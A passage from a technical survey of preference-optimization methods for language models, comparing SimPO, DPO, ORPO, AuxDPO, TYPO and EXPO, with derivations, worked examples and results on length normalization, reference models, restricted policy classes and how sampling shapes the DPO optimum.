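Without length normalization, SimPO did worse than DPO in both settings, and its models wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability rose from 0.34 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO. The reference model partly protects DPO from this length bias, because long responses have low probability under both the policy and the reference model, so the log-ratio depends much less on length.

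With length normalization, DPO scored almost as high as SimPO in the base setting. Without its margin (γ = 0), SimPO scored about four points below length-normalized DPO, so the reference model did help there when neither loss had a margin. In the instruct setting, length normalization lowered DPO's score by five points. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, since preferred responses tended to be longer in the base data, while the two responses had similar lengths in the instruct data. The benefit of normalization therefore depends on the dataset, and SimPO's instruct result needs some other explanation.

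### Replacing the KL penalty with entropy

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Barış Akgün derive the reference-free part of SimPO. They build on a proof by Liu and colleagues that DPO without a reference model corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The derivation follows DPO's order of assumptions but starts from a different objective.

1. Maximize the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x). Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses.

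2. Solve for the optimal policy, π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y)/α).

3. Solve for the reward, r(x, y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x).

4. Insert it into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses share Z(x), which cancels and leaves

   p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(α log π*(y_w|x) − α log π*(y_l|x)).

This is DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. No such distribution exists over responses of unlimited length, so the derivation needs a length limit, or rewards that fall fast enough with length for Z(x) to be finite. With a limit, the entropy bonus strongly favours long responses because there are so many more of them. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and all responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy puts 99.998% of its probability on responses of the maximum length.

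The result still lacks SimPO's length normalization and margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that neither follows from the derivation and call them "post-hoc empirical modifications". The ablation therefore gives little support to the derived part on its own. Liu and colleagues tested that part, without normalization or a margin, and it did not outperform DPO with a well-chosen β.

### Can length normalization be derived?

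Dividing α by the response length after step 3 would prevent the log Z(x) terms from canceling. Their coefficients would be α/|y_w| and α/|y_l|, leaving a difference of α log Z(x)(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, zero rewards and a maximum response length of 200 tokens, log Z(x) is about 2,164. For a preferred response of 200 tokens and a dispreferred one of 100, the leftover term would be about −10.8α, which is far too large to ignore.

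Introducing the length before solving works much better. The following calculation is not in either paper. Weight each response's contribution to the entropy by 1/|y|, and maximize

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − α Σ_y (1/|y|) π(y|x) log π(y|x).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) equals the same multiplier λ(x), as in the derivation of f-DPO:

r(x, y) − (α/|y|)(log π(y|x) + 1) = λ(x).

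Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = αa + α/|y| + λ(x). The multiplier cancels again, so the Bradley–Terry probability is the sigmoid of

α(a_w − a_l) + α(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|).

The first term is SimPO's score with α as β, and the second depends only on length. For a preferred response of 200 tokens and a dispreferred one of 100, the second terms differ by α(0.005 − 0.010) = −0.005α. With α = 2, the difference is −0.01, which would lower a predicted preference of 50% to 49.75%. By comparison, the smallest margin γ in the main SimPO experiments was 0.3. The difference is not negligible for very short answers, and reaches 0.95α between a one-token answer and a twenty-token answer.

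Adding a bonus of α/|y| to each response's reward in the objective removes the second term exactly. Length normalization can therefore be derived, provided it is introduced with the optimality assumption and not after it. The target margin still has to come from the choice model.

This derivation shows what SimPO's score assumes but does not justify the assumption. Weighting by 1/|y| makes the entropy bonus favor short responses instead of long ones. If all responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy's responses average 3.7 tokens, or 2 with the extra bonus, regardless of vocabulary size. Real rewards and finite training keep models away from this extreme, but the regularizer still favors shorter responses.

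### Length-normalized DPO

DPO with length normalization keeps the reference model and the Bradley–Terry model but replaces the total log-ratio h with h/|y|. Çağatan and Akgün describe this too as a practical fix on top of the KL derivation. The calculation above gives it a derivation as well. Replace the KL penalty with

β Σ_y (1/|y|)(π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − π(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)).

Every term in this sum is zero or positive, and the sum is zero only when the policy equals the reference model. Solving for the reward gives βh/|y| + λ(x), which is the length-normalized reward.

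Weighting individual tokens is harder. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's part of the KL penalty by a weight and then solves for the policy as DPO does. Huang, Li and colleagues call this policy only near-optimal because the weighted probabilities need not add up to one. A weight of 1/|y| avoids the problem because it is the same for all tokens in a response, so it multiplies the response's ordinary log-probability.

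Another way to control length is to penalize it in the objective. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts α|y| from the reward before solving for the policy. The resulting loss, R-DPO, has the extra term α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the sigmoid. When the preferred response is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair affects training less. In tests by Meng and colleagues, R-DPO scored lower than length-normalized DPO in the Mistral base setting (17.4% against 21.0%) but higher in the instruct setting (27.3% against 21.7%).

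Length-normalized DPO remains in use. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it, with β = 5, to keep differences in length from inflating the margin. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) combines it with a penalty meant to account for the fact that a policy's probabilities sum to one.

### Entropy regularization in online training

If SimPO corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus might also work in ordinary RLHF. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models generated new summaries during training, and a learned reward model scored them. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries.

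The reward for each summary was the reward model's score plus a bonus of −(β/|y|) log π(y|x), which has the same length normalization as SimPO's reward. The training algorithm treats this bonus as a fixed number when it computes a gradient. With an unrestricted policy class, training would therefore stop changing the policy where the reward model's score equals SimPO's reward plus a constant. This means the online runs and SimPO without a margin have the same ideal policy for a given reward.

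The concern in such experiments is over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the actual quality of the text falls. At a learning rate of 10^−6, all three models over-optimized quickly, whatever the strength of the entropy bonus. RLHF with a KL penalty was stable at that rate. Lower rates gave mixed results:

- The 1B model trained stably at 10^−7 and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus at all.
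- The 2.8B model over-optimized at 10^−7 and at 5 × 10^−8, and no setting beat the model before preference training.
- The 6.9B model was stable at 10^−7.

In the 1B runs, the entropy bonus shrank when training was stable and grew when the model over-optimized. Making the limit on each update much tighter did not stabilize the 2.8B model. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it prevented over-optimization in the 1B model at 10^−6 for some penalty strengths, but no strength produced a stable improvement in the 2.8B model.

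Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by what happens when the policy drifts. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus grows as a response becomes less probable, so it does nothing to return the policy to familiar text. It only pushes the policy to spread probability evenly across token sequences, most of which are gibberish that a reward model has never been trained on.

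The results come from one task, one model family and a single run per setting, so the odd behaviour of the 2.8B model could partly be chance. They are still a reason not to infer a method's safety from its derivation. Çağatan and Akgün prove that DPO's main guarantees, such as its ability to represent any Bradley–Terry preferences, carry over to the entropy version. These guarantees describe the optimal policy for a correct reward and don't cover errors in a learned reward or what happens during training. In these experiments, only the KL version was reliably stable.

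SimPO can be unstable too. In offline training of the 1B model at a learning rate of 10^−6, which suits DPO, every value of γ led to over-optimization, and larger margins made it worse. SimPO performed well at 2 × 10^−7. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that offline training succeeds because the responses stay fixed and the margin partly substitutes for the reference model. They found that the reference model's log-probability difference between the two responses stayed within a fairly narrow range during DPO training, so a constant could roughly replace it. Meng and colleagues credit small learning rates and varied data with keeping the model close to its starting point, but acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates.

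### ORPO: a supervised term instead of a reference model

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) makes no optimality assumption. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed it to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model only on preferred responses also raised the probability of dispreferred ones, because the fine-tuning loss does not penalize them.

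Let P = exp(a), the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. ORPO's loss is the usual supervised loss on the preferred response plus a constant λ times

−log σ(log(P_w/(1 − P_w)) − log(P_l/(1 − P_l))).

The sigmoid has the Bradley–Terry form, with the log-odds of P as the reward. Factorization enters through the per-token average, as in SimPO. When P is small, the odds are close to P, so this term approaches the SimPO loss with β = 1 and γ = 0.

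Hong and colleagues interpret P/(1 − P) as the odds that the model generates the response rather than something else. But P is an average over tokens, and this interpretation holds only for the response's actual probability. For a 100-token response with P = 0.5, the formula gives even odds, while the actual probability is 2^−100. They also state that the factor 1/(1 − P) in the gradient amplifies updates when P is low, but the factor increases with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9.

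The supervised term anchors the model in place of a reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that contrastive preference optimization (CPO) also uses a supervised term this way. CPO adds the term to the reference-free loss that the entropy derivation produces, without length normalization. In the Mistral instruct setting, the CPO-trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 50% longer than the SimPO-trained model's.

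A supervised term seems to protect some abilities at the expense of others. With the Llama-3 base model, Meng and colleagues measured 50.0% on GSM8K after ORPO, compared with 46.3% before preference training, 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the same base model scored 12.2% after ORPO and 22.0% after SimPO. Adding a supervised term to SimPO had a similar effect on the Llama-3 instruct model with ArmoRM labels, raising its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowering its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

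In ORPO's original results, a Mistral model trained with ORPO won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr-β, a Mistral model trained with DPO, won 11.0%. The standard errors were about one point each. Liu and colleagues later found that DPO outperforms ORPO when β is set suitably.

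## Optimality when the model cannot represent every policy

DPO keeps the optimality assumption that ORPO drops. It first solves for the best policy π* without restriction, then limits the search to policies a neural network can represent, whereas RLHF limits the search first. The order matters only if the network can't represent π*, in which case DPO and RLHF yield different policies.

In the standard derivation, the KL-regularized objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), so with the correct reward RLHF picks the representable policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*). DPO picks the representable policy whose margins best predict the raters' labels, and its loss does not measure the reward that policy would earn.

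### DPO as a projection

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Aditya Gopalan, Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Debangshu Banerjee describe DPO's choice exactly. Suppose that raters prefer one response in a pair with probability p and that the policy's margin implies a probability q. The average DPO loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the raters' choices, which training cannot change. KL(p‖q) is the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities p and q. With unlimited data, DPO therefore minimizes

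Σ n(y, y′) KL(p(y ≻ y′)‖q(y ≻ y′)),

where n(y, y′) counts how often the data compare y with y′. This is a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards β log(π/π_ref) that the network can express, with a distance that depends on the pair counts. If that set contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the policy fits frequent pairs at the expense of rare ones.

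### How pair counts can reverse a ranking

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three responses, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Each pair on its own would lead to a different answer:

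- The first response beats the third by a reward of 1, which calls for βθ = 1.
- The first response trails the second by 1, which calls for 2βθ = −1.
- The second response beats the third by 2, which calls for βθ = −2.

DPO has to compromise according to the counts. The table works out the example for β = 1, with unlimited labels.

| Training | θ | Probabilities | Expected reward | Reward minus KL |
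|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% first–third, 5% each other pair | 0.60 | 0.541 / 0.162 / 0.296 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.205 / 0.481 / 0.314 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, second–third only | −2.00 | 0.016 / 0.867 / 0.117 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −1.00 | 0.091 / 0.664 / 0.245 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

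When the first–third pair dominates the data, DPO halves the probability of the best response and makes the second-best response the most likely. The expected reward drops below that of the untrained model. If the other two pairs are equally common, this drop happens once the first–third pair makes up more than about 65% of the data. RLHF learns the correct reward from the same data, and its second stage then finds the best θ.

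The reversal occurs even though the labels are correct, the optimizer works, and the reference model gives every response a reasonable probability. Gopalan and colleagues stress that collecting more data of the same kind would not help. They prove their general results for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, but in this example the reward differences are exactly proportional to θ, so the reversal occurs for any β.

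The example depends on skewed counts. If both responses in each pair were drawn independently from the reference model, all three pairs would be equally common, and DPO would move in the right direction. But DPO can still move in the wrong direction when the counts are balanced, as a variation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose four responses have rewards 0, 6, −2 and −2, and the policy can change only the probability of the first, leaving the others equally likely. With a uniform reference model, the expected reward is 0.5. Lowering the first response's probability would increase the expected reward, because the others average 0.67. But the first response wins 59% of its comparisons, since it usually beats two of the three others. DPO with β = 1 therefore raises its probability from 25% to 32%, and the expected reward falls to 0.45. RLHF lowers the probability to 15%, and the expected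 reward rises to 0.57.

Both examples use tiny policies. They prove that DPO can fail in this way, but they don't show how often it does when the policy is a language model with billions of parameters.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues derive their remedy from an analysis of RLHF near the reference model. When β is large, the reward influences the best policy only through the average of r(x, y)∇log π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses, so two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy. The true reward can therefore be written as an implicit reward that the network can express plus a remainder δ that has no effect on which policy is best. Unlike RLHF, DPO also trains the policy to fit δ, which distorts the policy.

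AuxDPO adds a trainable offset δ(x, y) to each response's implicit reward inside the sigmoid, so the offsets can absorb the remainder. A constraint requires the average of δ(x, y)∇log π_ref(y|x) to be zero, which stops the offsets from absorbing the part of the reward that should change the policy.

In the three-response example, the constraint forces the first two responses to have equal offsets. Only θ can then account for the reward gap between them, so βθ = −0.5 regardless of how many times each pair is compared, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. RLHF has nearly the same solution when β is large. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and RLHF gives θ = −0.053. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and RLHF gives θ = −1.0, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF does.

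The AuxDPO proof assumes an offset for every possible response. A dataset of n pairs has only 2n offsets, while the constraint has one equation for each trainable parameter. When parameters greatly outnumber offsets, the only exact solution is usually to set every offset to zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, the implementation enforces the constraint approximately within each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing. The proof does not cover this version, so evidence for it must come from experiments.

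Gopalan and colleagues trained three models either on part of the test benchmark or on UltraFeedback. They measured accuracy as how often each model gave the correct or preferred response a higher probability than the alternative. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before training, with DPO first and AuxDPO second.

| Benchmark | Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
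|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Same benchmark | 57.1 / 63.3 | 39.6 / 45.8 | 53.1 / 61.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | UltraFeedback | 8.2 / 14.3 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 11.3 / 22.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Same benchmark | 56.0 / 66.7 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 55.1 / 65.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | UltraFeedback | 14.3 / 32.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve cases. IPO beat it once, on MMLU-Pro with the 1B model trained on UltraFeedback.

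A further test scored the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before training on UltraFeedback, the model answered 25.4% correctly. After training, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In biology, DPO lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 52.4%, while AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%. General preference data are unlikely to have taught the model that much biology, so part of the gain may come from how it presents its answers.

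If limited capacity causes DPO's problem, AuxDPO should help most when little of the network is trainable. The researchers varied the share of trainable layers from 25% to 100%, and also tried training only the last layer or small matrices added to it. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. But it also outperformed DPO when all the weights were trainable. An offset for each response could help in other ways, for instance by reducing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

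### Training constraints and the two directions of KL

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) lists weight decay, dropout, limited numerical precision and early stopping as restrictions on the policy, in addition to network size. For example, a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate can reach only policies within a limited number of gradient steps of the starting policy. Early stopping matters especially for DPO because, with one label per pair, DPO's unconstrained solution ignores the reference model.

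Their Theorem 3 states that RLHF and DPO can have different solutions under the same constraint, even if RLHF has the correct reward. The proof takes a simple case in which β = 1, each prompt has two responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The optimal policy π* then gives each response the same probability as the share of raters who prefer it. Apart from constants, the two losses are

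RLHF: KL(π‖π*)

DPO: KL(π*‖π).

KL(π*‖π) and KL(π‖π*) are both lowest at π = π*, so the direction matters only when a constraint rules out that policy. Minimizing KL(π*‖π) then spreads probability widely, because this divergence is large when π gives very little probability to a response that π* often gives. KL(π‖π*) is large when π often gives a response that is very rare under π*, so minimizing it favours concentrating probability on the responses π* gives most often.

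The DPO and RLHF solutions can differ when a policy can't distinguish between prompts. Suppose three prompts each have a short and a long answer, and 99%, 20% and 20% of raters prefer the short one. The policy has to give the short answer the same probability p for all three prompts. DPO's loss is lowest when p is the average of the three shares, 46%. The RLHF loss is lowest when the log-odds of p equal the average of the three log-odds, which gives 65%. The log-odds are the reward gaps, so the RLHF solution depends on how much better the short answer is for the first prompt, whereas the DPO solution depends on how often the short answer wins overall. The four-response example above fails for the same reason.

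The methods can have the same optimum even under a constraint. With only one such prompt and an upper limit on p, for example, both losses would be lowest at that limit. The optima differ when the constraint forces a trade-off between prompts or between responses.

Hu and colleagues also tested the effect numerically by training a policy over three responses with each loss, adding the same weight-decay penalty, α‖π_θ‖², to both. The learned policies were almost identical at α = 0 and moved considerably further apart as α grew. This confirms that the equivalence can break, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. At the test's β = 0.1, DPO's loss is much flatter around its minimum than the RLHF loss, so the same penalty moves the DPO policy further. Some of the gap therefore arises because the penalty is stronger relative to DPO's loss, an effect that a hard limit on the policy would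 have avoided.

They conclude that DPO's practical success can't simply be credited to its connection with RLHF, and that researchers should judge a loss by how it behaves under realistic constraints. They support this by deriving the DPO loss from an implausible assumption. They treat (π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x))^(β/2), and the same quantity for the reference model, as two draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance. Fitting the variance to each pair by maximum likelihood gives the logarithm of the sum of the two squares, which is the DPO loss plus a constant. Since an implausible assumption can lead to the same formula, a plausible derivation is weak evidence for a loss.

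### TYPO and EXPO: losses without a closed-form optimum

The alternative that Hu and colleagues propose, TYPO, skips the optimality assumption. Its loss is

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) − λ E[log π(y|x)],

where the expectation runs over responses y from the reference model. The left-hand term assumes that raters should prefer y_w to y_l with probability π(y_w|x)/(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), so the policy's own probabilities take the place of exponentiated rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. It is the same reference-free loss that came out of the maximum-entropy derivation, with a coefficient of one. The right-hand term is ordinary supervised training on samples from the reference model, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing KL(π_ref‖π). CPO has a similar structure, but its supervised term uses preferred responses.

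The same three researchers, with Lemin Kong, later developed this approach in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (EXPO). One of its two losses is the TYPO loss under a new name. The other is a squared loss. Write p_π for the preference probability that the policy implies by the formula above, and p_ref for the one that the reference model implies. The loss on a pair is

(p_π(y_w ≻ y_l) − λ p_ref(y_w ≻ y_l) − (1 − λ))², with λ between 0 and 1.

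When raters disagree, the average target is a mixture of the raters' preference and the reference model's. In the capital-city example, the reference model implies a probability of 0.2 for "Canberra" and the raters 0.75, so λ = 0.5 gives a target of 0.475. If all raters chose "Canberra", the target would be 0.6. Unlike DPO, this loss has a finite target even when all labels agree.

Two requirements motivate these losses. The first is that training should leave the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference model already matches the raters, while still improving it elsewhere. DPO fails this requirement. If the reference model and the raters both favour a response by 3:1, DPO with β = 1 moves the policy to 9:1. Hu and colleagues prove that IPO and every f-DPO loss also fail it. TYPO and EXPO keep the policy at 3:1 because that ratio minimizes both parts of the loss.

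The second requirement is that the policy should approach the raters' proportions as the regularization weakens. In a simulation where those proportions were 60%, 30% and 10%, TYPO came close to them with a very small λ. DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the most popular response.

Whether these are faults depends on the goal. Moving from 3:1 to 9:1 is correct if the aim is to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. A developer who wants the best answer may also prefer a policy that nearly always gives the most popular answer over one that gives an unpopular answer 10% of the time. The argument for EXPO is strongest when variety in the answers is itself valuable.

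In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on film reviews, GPT-4 judged the outputs of both EXPO versions significantly better than those of DPO and IPO. The simulations gave each prompt its own parameters, so they don't show whether training a real network on one prompt would disrupt its responses to another.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* argues that constraints on training do not undermine EXPO, since EXPO was never claimed to be equivalent to RLHF. This holds for EXPO's justification, but a restricted network can still distort its solution. In the three-response example with a uniform reference model, the preference term of TYPO equals the DPO loss with β = 1. When 90% of the pairs compare the first and third responses and λ is near zero, TYPO gives the same θ of 0.60 and the same reversed ranking as DPO. A larger λ pulls θ towards zero but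 cannot change its sign.

### When restricted classes still agree

RLHF avoided the reversal because its reward model could express the true reward, even though its policy could not express the optimum. If the reward model in the example had the same limits as the policy, it could express only multiples of (1, −1, 0), plus a constant. On the lopsided data it would learn the same compromise as DPO, with a coefficient of 0.60. The second stage would then produce θ = 0.60, so both methods would return the same bad policy.

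This holds in general if the classes match exactly. Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent. The reward model must be able to express the rewards

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), for π in Π,

and no others, where c(x) is any function of the prompt. The first stage of RLHF then minimizes the DPO loss over the same set of rewards and arrives at the implicit reward of DPO's policy. The best policy for that reward, out of all policies, is DPO's policy itself. Since Π contains it, the second stage returns it. The argument works for any dataset and does not require Π to contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward.

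Swamy and colleagues use a slightly different reward class, the functions log π(y|x) without the reference model. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, this class matches the policies exactly, and the two methods agree without further assumptions. With a reference model, log π and log(π/π_ref) can give different sets of rewards for a restricted network, so their theorem also needs Π to contain the best-fitting policies for both forms of the reward.

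*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* builds a similar match into a more complicated problem, in which the policy must maximize reward while keeping an expected cost, such as harmfulness, below a limit. Its method trains one policy with DPO on labels about reward, then uses that policy's implicit reward in a DPO-like loss on labels about cost, so it needs no separate cost model. Theorem 1 proves that this has the same optimal solutions as training a reward model and a cost model and then optimizing the policy. The theorem bounds the rewards and costs, and its policy classes have equivalent bounds on the log-ratios. As is usual in this literature, the experiments do not enforce these bounds.

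### Which model is the weaker one

Shi and colleagues compare a larger set of cases, including matched classes. They again assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and they judge policies by the KL-regularized objective.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
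| Policy class does not contain it | RLHF is at least as good | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

Shi and colleagues construct an example where only the policy is too weak and RLHF is strictly better than DPO, even though the reference model supplies the pairs. Collecting new pairs during training does not necessarily help. They analyze this theoretically using PILAF, a sampler that draws some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy shifted further from the reference model, and the other from a version shifted closer to it. When the policy's implicit rewards are nearly correct, this sampling makes the online DPO loss behave like the KL-regularized objective. But in their example, online DPO with PILAF does no better than ordinary DPO, because the policy still can't express the reward. However, when the policy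 and reward model are both too weak and their classes match, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO.

It is unclear which cell describes current practice. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly build the reward model from the same architecture and starting weights as the policy, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. A large difference in capacity is therefore unlikely, but the two may not match exactly, because a reward model scores a complete response, while an implicit reward must come from probabilities that the policy assigns token by token.

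"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" offers another explanation for the better results of two-stage online training. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one, so training may find a simple, accurate reward more easily than a good policy, even when the two models have the same capacity. The second stage then only has to search the much smaller set of policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In summarization experiments with Pythia models, where offline and online training both used DPO as the optimizer, the paper found more support for this explanation than for the others it considered, such as better regularization. If this explanation is correct, the advantage depends on which solutions training finds easily, which a comparison of what the models can represent does not capture.

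### Separating the network, the choice model and the data

In all the examples so far, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network is too small. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the opposite problem, where the network can be arbitrarily large but no reward function describes the raters.

Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, f(y, y′) is a difference of two rewards, so for any three responses

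f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

The left-hand side is the curl of the triangle. Wills and colleagues call the average of its square over random triples the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero if and only if the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model. Cyclic preferences violate this condition, but preferences with a clear order can too. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C 99% of the time, the curl is −3.8.

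They then bound the gap between the lowest average loss DPO can reach and the lowest that any preference predictor could reach. The upper bound has one part for the network's limits and another equal to the triangle-curl divided by 24. A larger network reduces only the first part. If preference probabilities stay away from zero and one, a lower bound shows that part of the gap remains for any network whose predicted probabilities also stay within fixed limits.

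The theorem's bounds are loose. For example, when three equally common responses form a cycle, each beating the next 90% of the time, DPO does best by giving all three the same reward. Its loss is then 0.245 above the minimum, while the theorem guarantees only that the gap is between 0.016 and 0.402.

This gap arises because DPO must express its predictions as differences between rewards, not because of the logistic loss. Wills and colleagues show that a predictor free to assign any number to any pair would recover the raters' true log-odds by minimizing that loss. In the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, the triangle-curl is zero, and the entire error comes from the one-parameter policy. The two analyses therefore describe separate failures, and both can occur in a real model.

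A finite dataset adds a third source of error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows but can increase with a larger network. The theory does not determine how large a network should be for a given amount of data.

Its result about network size is also hard to apply to language models. The theorem covers networks that take a whole prompt and response as one vector and output a score, and these scores define a policy only after normalization over every possible response. The theorem also gives little information about networks of realistic size. For 100-dimensional inputs, halving the bound on the network's error requires a roughly 30-million-fold increase in the product of depth and width, even under the most favourable smoothness assumption.

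Wills and colleagues relate the loss to contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. They prove that this accuracy falls short of its best possible value by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the capital-city example, a policy that still favours "Sydney" can have the best possible accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether the odds have shifted towards "Canberra".

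## What preference data, the reference model and training code change

The derivations assume an ideal source of comparisons between complete responses. A real training run uses whatever pairs someone collected, a particular reference model, and a library that masks, pads and truncates the text. Some of these details change the target policy, while others affect only speed and memory.

### Which pairs the data contain

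The DPO optimum does not depend on how often each pair appears if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy class is unrestricted, and the comparisons connect all the responses. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a sampling distribution μ, the DPO optimum is the same for every μ only if the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

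Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. When the three responses are equally common, B has the highest win rate, 0.63 against 0.57 for A, because it almost always beats C. If the raters' preferences stay the same but C makes up only 10% of the samples and A and B 45% each, A leads by 0.56 to 0.50. IPO ranks log-ratios by win rate, so its order of A and B changes once C's share drops below about 20%, and DPO's order changes at the same point. With β = 1, DPO's implicit reward for B is 0.29 above A's in the first dataset and 0.21 below it in the second.

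Response A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences. For any particular set that has such a winner, they construct a μ that makes IPO rank it first, which puts more weight on the better responses. Using this μ would require estimating the preferences before collecting the data.

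μ can't change the order in which IPO ranks responses if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when A ranks above B and B above C, raters prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition, but μ still changes the distances between responses. For three equally common responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, neighbouring win rates differ by 0.204. If the best response makes up half the samples and the others a quarter each, the top two win rates differ by 0.211 and the bottom two by 0.190. Chen and colleagues give a general condition under which sampling more of the better responses widens the gap between two of them.

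One way to check a dataset is to reweight its pairs, train again, and see whether the ranking of held-out responses changes. For prompts with at least three responses and several labels per pair, the triangle-curl directly measures the departure from Bradley–Terry.

### Responses that the data leave out

The DPO loss depends only on responses in the data, so it does not determine the probabilities of other responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the data and the reference model can also cover different responses. The data may omit answers that the reference model often gives and may contain good answers that it almost never gives. An answer with a reference probability of e^−200 needs a reward advantage of roughly 200β to become likely. The best answers may be missing from both the data and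 the reference model's typical output.

Kim and colleagues also work out which responses gain probability in a single gradient step, treating each response as independent of the others. A response gains probability if its true win rate against the responses it is paired with in the data exceeds the win rate the policy implies. The implied rate starts at one half, so a good response that is paired only with better ones loses probability at first.

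Real responses are not independent, because similar texts share most of the network's computation. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response and another similar in meaning gained probability, the dispreferred response lost it, and the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed. After a step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses had lost probability, which they attribute partly to such interactions between pairs.

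They then tested better data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from the released Tulu 3 fine-tuned version. The first run used the original UltraFeedback pairs. The second replaced each preferred response with the best of several samples from the reference model, as scored by a reward model. The third continued training the second model, using new preferred responses sampled from it. The second model beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, and the third beat the second in 52.1% and the first in 58.6%. The new responses were both better and closer to what the model already wrote, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The third model also had an additional round of training.

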